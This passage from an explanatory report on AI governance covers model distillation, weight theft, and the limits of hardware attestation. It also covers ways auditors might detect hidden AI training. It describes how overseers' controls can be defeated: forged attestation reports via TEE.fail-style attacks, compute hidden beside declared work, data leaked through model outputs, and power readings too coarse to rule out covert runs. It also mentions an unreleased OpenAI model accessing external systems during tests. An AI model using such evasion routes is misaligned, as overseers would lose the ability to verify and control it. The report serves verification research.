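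Distillation copies part of what a model can do without copying the model. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. A Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), includes an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

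A gate on the teacher model's answers would probably not stop a developer from training a student model on them. Such a gate checks one answer at a time, and a correct solution to a hard problem breaks no rule about dangerous content. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of answers to build competing models, but the gate cannot detect how a customer later uses an answer. The student then runs on its developer's machines without the teacher's gate.

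Rules about who may use a model don't control where its answers end up either. Another Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems.

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.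 Chan reports that the companies also allegedly sent requests by several pathways to gain unauthorised access, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. Distillation is indeed common and is not illegal, but a good part of the American complaint concerns how the companies got access. AsiaOne reports that in talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese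 officials had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

Sources also disagree about how much capability distillation transfers. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and training the student model still takes computing power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

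Providers can notice distillation because it leaves large numbers of queries on their systems, but closing an account does not recover the answers already taken. Just Security recounts that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that by September 2026 the agencies could list which models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests. By the agencies' account, the practice had then continued for almost two years.

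### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts defences into five security levels by the attackers they should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most insiders, and level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels are useful because they require a developer to specify which attackers it is defending against, whereas "our weights are encrypted" could describe a level 2 or a level 5 system.

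Publicly confirmed thefts of weights are rare. Axios mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer accused of passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, but trade secrets are not a finished model. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of its models. No outsider had to break in because the customer already had the model, as does any operator who holds readable weights.

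The small number of known cases may mean that theft is rare, or that developers seldom discover or admit it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so no missing file alerts the developer. Key release protects an encrypted file only while the thief has no key, and it does not protect a readable copy.

### False information

A gate checks a record that somebody has to fill in, and in the design Das describes, that record states the purpose of the act. Suppose the policy lets staff export customer records for customer support but not for marketing. A marketing team that enters "customer support" gets its export if nothing else in the request looks wrong. The digest shows that the stated purpose wasn't changed after approval, but not that it was true.

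Labels on AI-generated content have the same weakness. Das proposes that the gate block publication of AI-generated material until it carries the required marker, and the record has a field for whether AI generated the material. If the publisher enters "no", the gate will not require a marker. Software that detects AI text could check the publisher's answer, but the detector's mistakes would then affect the gate's decisions.

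Physical systems depend on sensors in a similar way. In another of Das's examples, an AI agent may open an industrial valve to 35% on its own but needs an operator's approval and a safe pressure reading to open it further. A faulty or altered pressure sensor can make a dangerous opening look safe. The gate can reject an old reading, but it can't detect a false one unless it has another sensor's reading to compare it with.

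Approvals can be false too. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, the AI Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Das's checkpoint would refuse two approvals from the same account, but it would accept them from one supervisor using two accounts, because it checks only credentials.

The usual remedy is to get each fact from someone with no reason to falsify it. The bank could confirm the name on the recipient's account, and an independent firm could install and seal the pressure sensor. This works fairly well for facts that leave traces outside the company, but badly for the purpose of a request, because often only the person making it knows why they want the data.

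A company can also get around a gate without entering anything false. Three genuine payments of €8,000 to one supplier each fall below the €10,000 threshold, so none of them requires approval. A rule that adds up payments over a month would catch this, so the fix is to change the policy, not the technology.

### When a laboratory owns the gate

An AI laboratory usually owns the controls on its own models. OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and began rewriting its safety rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold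 over cyber risks* describes new monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Among European respondents, only 21% said their organisation could do it within half an hour.

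OpenAI's halt system can be a strong gate against a misbehaving model or an engineer who ignores the rules, but it is much weaker against OpenAI's own management. Somebody has to give the halt order, and OpenAI decides who can give it, which work to monitor, and when a paused run may resume. If a competitor were about to release a better model, OpenAI's managers could relax these controls without bypassing anything.

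The written rules have the same owner. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the EU. The company says it will update the document as its processes and those requirements change, which is sensible because rules for a fast-moving technology would otherwise go out of date. California's law adds some outside pressure by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the developer still writes most of that framework.

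OpenAI stopped profitable work in August 2026 and accepted the cost of extra monitoring, so its controls have some practical effect. The pause is good evidence of what its management wanted then, but weaker evidence of what the same or a different management would do under more commercial pressure.

### Defeating a gate and avoiding one

An operator defeats a gate by getting a forbidden act through it, for example by tampering with the gate or giving it false information. An operator avoids a gate by using a route that never reaches it, such as an ungated tool, another provider, another country, an open-weight model or a distilled copy. Stealing a model's weights can involve both, because the thief may have to defeat the protection around the weights once and can then run the copy without the gate as often as they like.

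Stronger hardware makes a gate harder to defeat. O'Gara and colleagues want chips that resist tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Such chips would deter many operators who could break today's chips, and would make it harder to steal weights from a protected machine. They would do little about false information, because even a tamper-proof chip cannot verify a marketing team's stated reason for wanting customer records.

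Better protection for the gated machine does not prevent avoidance. Suppose our company keeps its approved model on a perfectly secure server and does the forbidden work with another model on an ordinary server. The secure server still produces valid, accurate attestation reports. The ordinary server produces none, and the regulator doesn't request any because it doesn't know that server exists.

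Hardware could help prevent an operator from moving the work to another server only if that server also had to contain a gate, or if the work needed someone outside the company to take effect, as when a bank checks a payment. For a company that only wants a written answer, downloading another model is likely to be far cheaper than attacking a chip, so a tougher chip will seldom change what the company does.

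## Does attestation hold when the operator owns the machine?

Suppose the company with the payment agent runs its model behind a gate in a TEE, on a server in its own building, and sends the regulator a fresh attestation report every morning. The signature on each report depends on a secret key inside a processor that the company owns. The company can open the server whenever it likes without the regulator seeing.

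Chipmakers designed server TEEs for customers who rent machines in the cloud and worry mostly about attacks through software, such as a hacked hypervisor or an administrator who reads memory remotely. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, the company behind the GPU speed tests, explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD assumes the cloud company might misuse the hypervisor but will not attack the hardware it hosts. That assumption is fair for a large cloud company, which has physical security and would lose customers if anyone caught it tampering. When a gate runs on a company's own server, the assumption has to hold for the company that the gate restrains.

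### Three physical attacks

Two research teams published three attacks on TEEs in September and October 2025. Each attack requires someone to open the server and fit a small device inside it.

| Attack | Protection it broke | Equipment | Time | What the attacker could then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Forge Intel attestation reports |
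| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, also with DDR4 | About $50 | Brief access | Read SGX-protected memory and defeat SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | 3 or 15 minutes, depending on the account | Forge Intel reports, pass NVIDIA's GPU check without protection, and extract keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

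SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how the team from Georgia Tech and Purdue used forged reports to attack blockchain networks that rely on TEEs in other people's machines. On Phala and Secret, the forgeries gave them keys to the whole network's private data. On Crust, a storage network, they could fake the proof that a machine was storing the files it was supposed to.

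Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. The Leuven researchers warn that it leaves no trace and that maintenance staff or a government could get the access it needs. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* adds that an attacker could also tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

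The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for AI because it works on current servers and extends to GPUs. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with the fully trusted "UpToDate" status, which let them sign a report about any software, running on any computer, with no TEE involved. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that one of their forged reports passed at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsense where the measurements should have been.

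The GPU result follows from the Intel one because NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. A forged report for that virtual machine therefore undermines the GPU's report too. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own GPU, then ran AI workloads that passed NVIDIA's check despite having no protection.

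A company that could forge the gate's report even once would defeat key release, because it would receive the decryption key in ordinary memory and could decrypt the weights there.

The attack cost less than people expected. Earlier work had put the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, and some TEE users had dismissed physical attacks as something only well-funded laboratories could do. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand equipment and think a hobbyist could do the same. The Ritual essay puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a figure of three minutes. The difference doesn't matter for an owner who has the machine all year. The passage Schneier quotes also says that the attacker must first compromise the operating system, which might stop a thief but not an owner who installed it.

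The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because an owner who used the attack in a private server room would leave very little evidence for outsiders to find.

### Why the chipmakers will not repair it

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attacks work, but both say that physical attacks are outside what they promised. Intel (2025) points out that it had already said in 2021 that its memory encryption provides some secrecy against a person with physical access but does not stop that person from altering data or putting old data back. It therefore did not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) names the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and does not change Intel's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments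 through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations.

Chipmakers could do little to fix machines already in use, even if they wanted to. They correct many processor flaws by updating the microcode, low-level instructions inside the processor, but the engine that encrypts memory is a fixed circuit. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change it.

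The weakness is that that circuit always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so anyone who can observe the memory can tell when a value repeats. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this by mixing in something that changed with every write. But that version covered only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up the stronger method to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues say that achieving both scale and strong encryption needs more research. Sakurai thinks that, as of 2026, waiting for better hardware is unrealistic.

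Vendors sometimes protect against more than they promise. Some newer Xeons have an integrity mode that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, though Intel does not claim that it stops TEE.fail. In December 2025 AMD released firmware to defend against a different physical attack, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the update as an additional layer of defence against an attack outside AMD's threat model. Such fixes are welcome, but a regulator could not count on vendors to provide more of them.

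Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat that TEEs should withstand. Asad and colleagues reply, in effect, that the attacks confirm it was wise to exclude physical access. They are right that AMD never promised to protect against it, but the exclusion still rules out using TEEs to constrain an operator who owns the machine. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article by Dan Goodin, found that none of the chipmakers displays the exclusion prominently, and counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about their TEEs. A regulator who relied on a supplier's brochure could easily believe that the TEE shut the operator out.

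### A software attack on older AMD processors

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) showed that on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, the EPYC Milan generation, an attacker with full control of the host's software can forge attestation reports without physical access. Guarding the building therefore isn't enough to prevent forgery on these processors.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first part of this a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second part, AMD replied that no action was necessary because that part depends on the first. But a forged report can list any firmware version, so a regulator cannot tell from the report whether a Milan machine has the 2021 fix. A prudent regulator would refuse all reports from Milan processors.

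AMD's notice covers the EPYC 7003 series (Milan), its embedded version and one series of Threadripper PRO workstation processors. It lists no later EPYC generation, and Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan. However, AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a separate flaw in the later fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt data inside a confidential virtual machine. Corrupting data is less serious than forging a report, but this attack also requires no physical access.

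### Secrecy, software and custody

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes three guarantees that people tend to confuse: confidential execution, attestation of the software, and custody, which means that a known party holds the machine and protects it from tampering.

Chipmakers supply confidential execution and attestation, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show who has custody of the machine. Google, for example, publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual engineer says anyone can run it on a machine in a basement and get an Intel TDX report that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. This seemed a minor gap before 2025. Now that someone who holds the machine can forge the report, confidential execution and attestation both depend on custody.

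Several blockchain networks let strangers join with their own hardware if they had a valid attestation report, and paid them for the work. Those strangers were much like a company with a gate on its own server, because they held the machine and some could profit by cheating. In BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. The Ritual essay reviewed how the affected networks responded. Every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation on who could join, or added them afterwards. This is probably the best real-world evidence on whether attestation alone restrains an owner, and the people with money at stake concluded that it does not.

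In a large cloud company's data centre, custody is fairly strong. The essay describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google. Fitting a device to a running server would take several people, any of whom might reveal it. A dishonest insider could still do it, and the equipment would fit in a briefcase, but most criminals would look for something easier.

### Who vouches for the machine?

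Several schemes try to make attestation also show who holds the machine. Most use the unique identifier of each server processor, which appears in the chipmaker's certificates or the attestation report. Someone trustworthy lists the identifiers of the processors in a secure building, and the verifier checks that the report comes from a listed processor. A forger who extracts a key from a machine at home fails this check, because the key works only with that machine's identifier. Sakurai notes that a processor could arrive with its key already compromised, so the new owner may need to reset it before use.

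**Proof of Cloud** is an alliance of organisations that keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Human witnesses check that a processor is under a given provider's control, and additions to the register need a majority vote. A verifier has to trust the witnesses, most of the alliance's members, and the provider that guards the machine after the witnesses leave. The alliance's specification also includes cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but only the human witnesses were in operation at the time of the Ritual essay. Inspecting every processor in person would be slow for a data centre with thousands of them, but it might be acceptable for a few machines that run a regulated model.

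In **Platform Ownership Endorsement**, Intel's own scheme, the owner of a server claims it by signing a certificate that contains the processor's identifier. A verifier has to trust that owner as well as Intel. If the owner resets the processor, the identifier changes and old certificates stop working, which helps after a suspected theft of keys. The Ritual essay describes the software as unfinished, but Sakurai's more recent paper says that Intel now ships it with its attestation tools. The scheme works only with Intel's TEEs. AMD has a narrower arrangement in which it issues special signing keys to registered cloud companies, so a verifier trusts both AMD and the cloud company.

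**TEE Anchor**, which Sakurai developed at the Japanese firm Acompany, applies the owner's-certificate idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organisation issues certificates for its own machines and can withdraw one without waiting for the chipmaker. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel's TDX. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in emulation because no production hardware existed. The design assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's machines, so a verifier has to trust the organisation's physical security and purchasing.

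A bank can use an owner's certificate to assure its customers that nobody has moved their data to a stranger's machine. The certificate doesn't help a regulator who suspects the owner. If our company certifies that it holds its own server securely, the regulator learns only that the company has the server. Custody endorsements restrain the company only if someone else, such as a cloud company or an independent data centre, holds the server and would refuse to give the company unsupervised physical access to it.

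The Ritual essay compares Amazon, Google and Microsoft and finds that customers of all three still have to trust the operator. Google signs its firmware but does not publish the source code. Microsoft has published the source code of the corresponding layer, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running version matches it. Amazon's Nitro system does not encrypt memory, and Amazon signs the attestation. So a regulator who moves a gate into the cloud has to trust the host instead of the company. That is often an improvement, since the host gains little when a customer evades a payment rule.

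RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) approaches custody by designing whole facilities to run trained models at Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them through data diodes (devices that let data pass in only one direction), and uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND says such a facility can be built with existing technology and recommends starting detailed design and prototypes now. Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for most commercial work, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

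Anyone who relies on such a facility has to trust the people who design, build and staff it. RAND aims to keep foreign states from stealing or manipulating a model, and thick walls serve that aim whoever owns them. They would stop an AI laboratory from misusing its own model only if the laboratory did not control the facility. Fixed software would help a little, since the owner could not secretly replace the gate between inspections, but the owner would presumably still choose the software.

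### The vendor's root key

All the schemes that build on attestation require trust in the chipmaker. AMD uses a root key to sign a key for each processor family, then uses that key to sign a certificate for each chip. A verifier accepts a report because this chain of signatures ends at AMD. Whoever controls the root key could therefore certify a chip that does not exist, and reports in that chip's name would pass every cryptographic check. Asad and colleagues describe the design as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

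This is a small worry for a European regulator checking a payment gate. AMD has no reason to forge certificates for a company that wants to skip approvals, and being caught would ruin AMD's business.

Dependence on the chipmaker is a serious problem between rival states. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so a Chinese inspector who relied on their signatures to check an American data centre would be relying on firms that the American government can give orders to. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points to national security letters, which are US demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The essay argues that the protection would fail if the government obtained both a cloud company's cooperation and the chipmaker's keys. It acknowledges that part of this is speculative,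 including the claim that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of every processor they sell. A demand for records is also quite different from an order to forge certificates.

Even without proof that any of this had happened, China would need good reason to think it could not happen in secret before accepting the reports, and it is hard to see what evidence Intel could offer. Washington would likewise be unlikely to accept reports about a Chinese data centre if the chain of signatures ended at a Chinese chipmaker.

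Using hardware from several countries helps rivals verify results, but it makes secrets harder to protect. If two rivals run the same calculation on processors that each of them trusts, they can compare the answers, and one uncompromised machine is enough to expose a false answer. However, each additional machine that holds a secret is another place to steal it from. Rivals could therefore check a shared test result this way, but they would not want to put the weights of their best models on each other's hardware to do it.

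A processor that nobody has to take on trust is a more distant possibility. The Trustless TEE Initiative supports research into open chip designs, ways to inspect a finished chip without destroying it, and keys derived from tiny physical variations in the silicon. The programme for the signing component alone will take four years.

### Which adversaries attestation can handle today

Attestation is more than adequate against a careless employee, who will not forge a report and probably has no idea that one exists.

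Attestation is also adequate against most criminals if the server is in a well-guarded data centre, has current firmware and does not use a Milan processor. A criminal who takes over the administrator's account from abroad cannot replace the gate without changing its measurement. New software flaws will appear, so the verifier has to keep raising the minimum firmware version it accepts. A criminal who bribes a data-centre technician is harder to stop, but this is probably rare for supplier payments.

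Whether attestation works against the company itself depends on who has physical control of the server. If the server is in the company's own building, attestation is inadequate, because the equipment for a physical attack costs under $1,000, the company has unlimited time, and the chipmakers have said they will not defend against such attacks. Many companies still wouldn't try, since forging a report is deliberate fraud and the engineers involved might talk, but this deterrent is legal, not technical. If an independent host holds the server and the regulator checks the processor's identifier against the host's list, attestation gives reasonable assurance that the company has not altered the gate on that machine.

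Attestation is inadequate against a state, even in a guarded building, because the state may be able to give orders to the guards, the host and the chipmaker that signs the certificates.

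## Can an auditor show that nothing else is running?

A valid attestation report covers only one confidential virtual machine, even when an independent host guards the company's server. The hypervisor that started that machine can start a second one on the same hardware, with a different model and no gate. Neither machine can inspect the other, so the first machine's report stays valid and accurate whatever the second one does. Gloria Z calls this "the gaping hole" in plans to build AI verification on TEEs.

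To rule out hidden computation, an auditor must establish *completeness*, meaning that all computation on a set of chips, or in a country, has been accounted for. A limit on training large models requires completeness because someone could break it by training in secret, without any outsider's cooperation. The payment gate doesn't require it, since a hidden model would still lack a credential that the bank accepts.

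### What 1% can hide

Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The attestation reports seem to show compliant work on every GPU, but the operator uses 1% of the capacity for something else.

- The whole site performs 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second.
- The hidden 1% performs 10^17 operations a second.
- Reaching 10^24 operations takes 10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

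(Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days.) The 10^24 figure is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

How large a gap an auditor can tolerate depends on the rule's threshold. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The hidden 1% would take about 32 years to reach that total. To rule out a violation within a year under the stricter threshold, an auditor has to account for all but about 0.3% of the site's computing.

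### What the auditor has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the auditor's task into four subgoals:

- **1A:** the declared models and their outputs were produced as the operator claims.
- **1B:** the declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as an acceptable score on a safety test.
- **2A:** the operator has accounted for all use of the known data centres.
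- **2B:** nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for violations.

Attestation helps mostly with 1A and 1B. The second virtual machine is a failure of 2A, and a secret building is a failure of 2B.

For agreements between states on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. But they expect operators to be able to circumvent the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

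### Recording what enters and leaves

Hidden work is of limited use if its results can't leave the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting a device to every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The device computes a digest of each group of data packets and sends only the digest to the auditor, while the operator keeps the data.

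Later, the auditor picks some digests at random and the operator has to produce the data behind them. A separate secure facility checks that the data match the digests, reruns the work and releases only a result in an agreed format. The operator can't rewrite its records to suit the audit, because the auditor already has the digests. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, summarises the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after".

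Random sampling keeps the workload manageable. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, an auditor who checks 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Sampling therefore works well against an operator who cheats routinely but is unlikely to catch one who needs to cheat only once.

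Rival states would not trust each other's chips to compute the digests, so Cankaya and colleagues avoid any processor that both sides must trust. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the cable, so each side can check the other's equipment without interfering with it. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs.

The design has two large gaps. First, it assumes that no other channel leads out of the building, so somebody has to guard the site. This is the payment gate's sole-path condition applied to a whole data centre. Second, legitimate AI outputs can carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 0.1 bits per token, even when the auditor reruns the work with existing methods. For 200,000 GPUs at full output, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, but the leak is far too large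 for a treaty about model weights.

Nobody has yet tested the complete device. A simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers have built similar traffic filters that run at 100 gigabits a second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

### Running the work again

The 0.1 bits per token come from rounding. GPUs add numbers in parallel and round after each step, so a different order of addition can change the last digits. An auditor who reruns a declared job may therefore get a slightly different answer than an honest operator did, and has to accept near matches.

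*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that this tolerance is mostly unnecessary. Two standard software packages each reproduced their results bit for bit when the hardware model, software versions, settings and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, because these routines added numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of the conditions that must stay the same rarely change, so the operator only has to record one extra number, the batch size, each time the model runs. An earlier fix made results independent of batch size but reduced throughput by about 20%.

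The auditor may not need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the exact results of four NVIDIA GPU models, including the A100 and H100. This could suit a country that does not want to hand over its best chips for inspection.

An exact match is strong evidence for subgoal 1A but helps less with 2A, because an auditor can only rerun work that the operator has declared. Rerunning a job can still expose padding. If an operator claims that a job occupied 100 GPUs for an hour and the auditor finds that it needs only 90, the other ten were free for something else. The rounding pattern can also reveal a false batch size, but not reliably, because some batch sizes gave identical results in Cankaya's tests.

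### Challenging the memory

A GPU has a fixed amount of fast memory, 141 gigabytes on NVIDIA's H200. Suppose the operator says an approved model fills most of it. The auditor can ask without warning for a small calculation that uses the model's weights, and set a deadline too short for the GPU to fetch them from elsewhere. If the answer arrives in time, the weights were probably in that memory, leaving less room for another model.

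Gloria Z suggests using such challenges to detect unreported work or a swapped model, and Cankaya lists "memory pinging" as an optional addition to network taps. A challenge only covers the moment when the auditor makes it, and a small hidden model could still fit in the remaining memory. Such a challenge is better at catching an operator who has replaced the approved model than one who runs something else beside it.

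### How much computing a power meter can miss

Every operation uses energy, so an auditor might hope to use the electricity bill to calculate how much computing took place. The meter could sit outside the operator's equipment, so the auditor would not have to trust the chips.

The energy used per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Even within one declared number format, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. The card's idle power draw also varied, by up to 41 watts after allowing for meter error. The same power reading can therefore correspond to many different amounts of computation.

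They derived a formula for the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading can't exclude, as a fraction of what the machine could do in its declared format. In simplified form, it is the smaller of two limits:

- **Energy:** (declared utilisation × uncertainty in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in idle power per unit of capacity) ÷ energy per hidden operation
- **Machine time:** (1 − declared utilisation) × speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one

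The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the machine. Uncertainty about the declared work then contributes 0.90 and uncertainty about idle power 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed one because hidden work could use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. At 100% utilisation the total falls to zero because no machine time is left, but only if the auditor has confirmed that the declared work ran.

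The formula assumes everything favours the cheat at the same time, which may not be physically possible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran real pairs of honest and cheating workloads that used the same energy. The cheating runs hid up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case for this hardware is between 0.41 and 1.16.

Extra information reduces the upper figure:

| What the auditor also knows or assumes | Largest hidden fraction |
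|---|---|
| Declared number format only | 1.16 |
| Energy use of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles one of two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
| Idle power is that of a card already in use | 0.059 |

Each row includes the conditions from the rows above it. The second row also requires the auditor to know the GPU's clock speed, and no method for determining it is ready to deploy. If the auditor doesn't know the clock speed, the figure stays at about 1.

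Even the best result, 5.9%, is about 20 times the 0.3% that an auditor could tolerate in Gloria Z's data centre. Hidden work at 5.9% would reach 10^24 operations in about 20 days, and at 41% in less than three. These figures are only illustrative, because the measurements come from single A100s and the formula does not yet cover a whole facility. Still, power readings are too imprecise to show by themselves that nothing else is running.

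### Recognising training from outside

An auditor who can't measure how much computing is happening may still be able to tell whether it is training a model or using one to answer questions. When a model answers questions, data passes through it in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, and then an update that changes them. These extra steps leave a pattern in the GPU's activity.

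*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI work, about 117 GPU-hours, and built a classifier from them. It also worked on GPU models left out of the data used to build it.

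The readings reach the auditor through software that the operator controls, so the operator can report false ones unless the hardware protects them. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and list what a real system would need, including a tamper-resistant way to read the counters and a signed channel to the auditor. Telemetry therefore depends on protected hardware, much as attestation does.

An external probe avoids that dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. Their classifier used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The auditor would own the probe but would need access to the machine and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

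Both studies taught a computer to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a detector to recognize only the declared work and flag everything else. The test used one H200 GPU and one small model of 168 million parameters. In a day of recordings, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Kimpson's count of 188 includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on.

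A treaty inspector is more likely to get a meter on the building's power supply than a probe on every GPU. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. The detector needs a fairly ordinary meter that takes two readings a second. The paper tests it only on simulated data.

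| Experiment | Scale tested | Detection | False alarms | Against an operator trying to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
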